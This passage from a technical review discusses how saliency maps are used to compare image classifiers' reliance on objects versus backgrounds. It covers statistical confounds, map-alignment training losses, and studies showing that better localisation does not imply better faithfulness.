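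If each map explains the model's own answer, a difference in accuracy can change how the models' average object focus compares. *FVG-PT* (2026) shows Grad-CAM examples in which CLIP, or a version adapted with trained prompts, tends to focus away from the object when it makes a mistake. Suppose two models both have 60% of their saliency on the object when they are right and 40% when they are wrong. A model with 95% accuracy then averages 59%, and one with 80% accuracy averages 56%. This difference comes entirely from accuracy. Explaining the true class for every photograph avoids the problem. Using only photographs that both models classify correctly also avoids it, but leaves out the cases where relying on the background does the most harm.

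Finally, two training runs of one architecture may produce classifiers that use different cues, like the two that Żołna and colleagues imagine, which use opposite halves of a doubled picture. Suppose three runs of architecture A put 52%, 58% and 64% of their saliency on the object, and three runs of architecture B put 58%, 64% and 70% there. The averages differ by 6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.9 points, so the runs don't establish that B focuses more on the object. With only one run of each, a tester could get 64% for A and 58% for B, and report that A does.

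### Using one method for every model

A common reply is that the comparison is fair if every model is tested with the same saliency method and settings. Even an inaccurate method could then rank the models correctly, because its errors would cancel. For example, if Grad-CAM understated the object's share of the saliency by 20 percentage points for two models, the measured difference between the models would still be correct.

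Using the same saliency method for every model cancels the method's errors only if they are equal across models, and differences in grid and layer make them unequal across architectures. It also leaves open which method to use, and the choice can change the ranking. In the pointing game, VGG16 and ResNet-50 ranked in opposite orders under plain gradients and Grad-CAM. The RIVAL10 study used Grad-CAM and the same threshold for every model, and its maps did not reproduce the models' differences in RFS.

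The reply is stronger when the models share an architecture, for example when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, because the grid, the layer and the way the model computes its scores are the same. But training can still change how well a saliency method works, as adversarial training did for the plain gradient in BlockMNIST.

A fair comparison requires the same saliency method for every model, but that alone is not enough. The tester can check whether the method's errors are equal across models by training each model to depend on a known cue. The tester can also check the ranking by repeating the comparison with a method that works differently, such as occlusion. If the rankings disagree, only changing the image can show which model relies more on the background.

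### Training a model to focus on the object

Some researchers make object focus a goal of training. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) describes fine-tuning vision transformers with relatively few photographs and object masks. The models were trained to give confident answers and to produce relevance maps with high values on the object and low values on the background. They became markedly more accurate on photographs that differed from the training data. This gain in accuracy is better evidence than an improved map, because it concerns the models' answers.

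Hundal and colleagues add a similar term to the ordinary training loss:

λ × (average map value outside the mask − average map value inside it)

The map is a Grad-CAM map scaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the term. If the average is 0.3 outside the object and 0.6 inside, the term is −0.3λ, and training tries to lower it further. They tested six architectures on photographs of pets and flowers and on breast ultrasound scans. Their main comparison is with training that takes its target regions from CLIP instead of from masks:

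| Model and images | IoU, masks | IoU, CLIP regions | Accuracy, masks | Accuracy, CLIP regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pets | 67.1% | 2.5% | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| ViT-B/16, pets | 80.2% | 3.2% | 85.5% | 85.9% |
| Swin, flowers | 72.3% | 12.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| MaxViT, ultrasound | 38.7% | 2.6% | 89.9% | 90.3% |

Training with masks gave the higher accuracy in only half of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy in most cases, sometimes by a lot, but it lowered the ViT's accuracy on pets from 86.6% to 84.0%.

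The two ViTs in the table recognise pets equally well, although one model's maps barely overlap the animals. That model probably also uses the animal, which Grad-CAM fails to mark, since it is unlikely to identify breeds from the background alone. The removal tests fit this explanation. When Hundal and colleagues removed pixels in the order given by the maps, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for models trained with masks, so their maps better identified the pixels that mattered. Training with masks may therefore have made the maps more accurate without making the models depend more on the object. The overlap, removal and accuracy results can't show whether that dependence also increased, but a background swap could.

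In principle, a model can satisfy such a loss without changing any answer. Suppose it recognises boats only by the water:

boat logit = 3 × water

car logit = 3 × road

On a photograph with boat and water, each with a strength of 1 and an equal area, the scaled map for "boat" is 0 on the boat and 1 on the water. Adding 30 × boat to both logits changes the map to 1 on the boat and 0.1 on the water, and the loss term falls from λ to −0.9λ. The shared term leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the classifier still predicts "boat" for an empty sea. There is no sign that this happened to any great extent in the networks of Hundal and colleagues, since their removal test measured probabilities, and removing the boat from this classifier's photographs wouldn't change those. But a test that measured only the map or the logit would not detect the problem.

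Among other methods, *FVG-PT* guides CLIP towards the object while adapting its prompts. In *SVD-ViT*, Murata and Hotta (2026) alter the transformer to prioritise features of the object, and they report higher accuracy. *ForAug* (2025) changes only the training images. It cuts out the objects, fills the holes and pastes the objects onto other backgrounds during training. This makes the background a less reliable cue, which encourages the model to use the object, whatever its saliency maps look like.

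#### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested a method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, or CGC. It doesn't use object masks. Instead it rewards a model if flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, and compared the maps with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists:

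| Measure | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Peak of the map inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, while one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report localisation and faithfulness separately. The results support this, but they don't show that CGC leaves faithfulness unchanged. The insertion and deletion differences are no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients, and the study covers one architecture, one saliency method and one random seed. The faithfulness scores also come from two different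 models, so a difference in scores can come from how each model responds to damaged images as well as from its maps.

Hundal and colleagues found gains in both localisation and faithfulness, which doesn't contradict this result. They trained directly on masks and changed the maps far more. The two can improve together, but a gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the other.

The networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but only 3.2% of the saliency lay inside the tumour with ordinary training and 5.1% with CGC. Earlier work found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, partly because the slices chosen for each type show different anatomy. If a network uses this shortcut, a saliency map that falls outside the tumour is correct. Training that moves the map onto the tumour without changing what the network relies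 on would then hide the problem.
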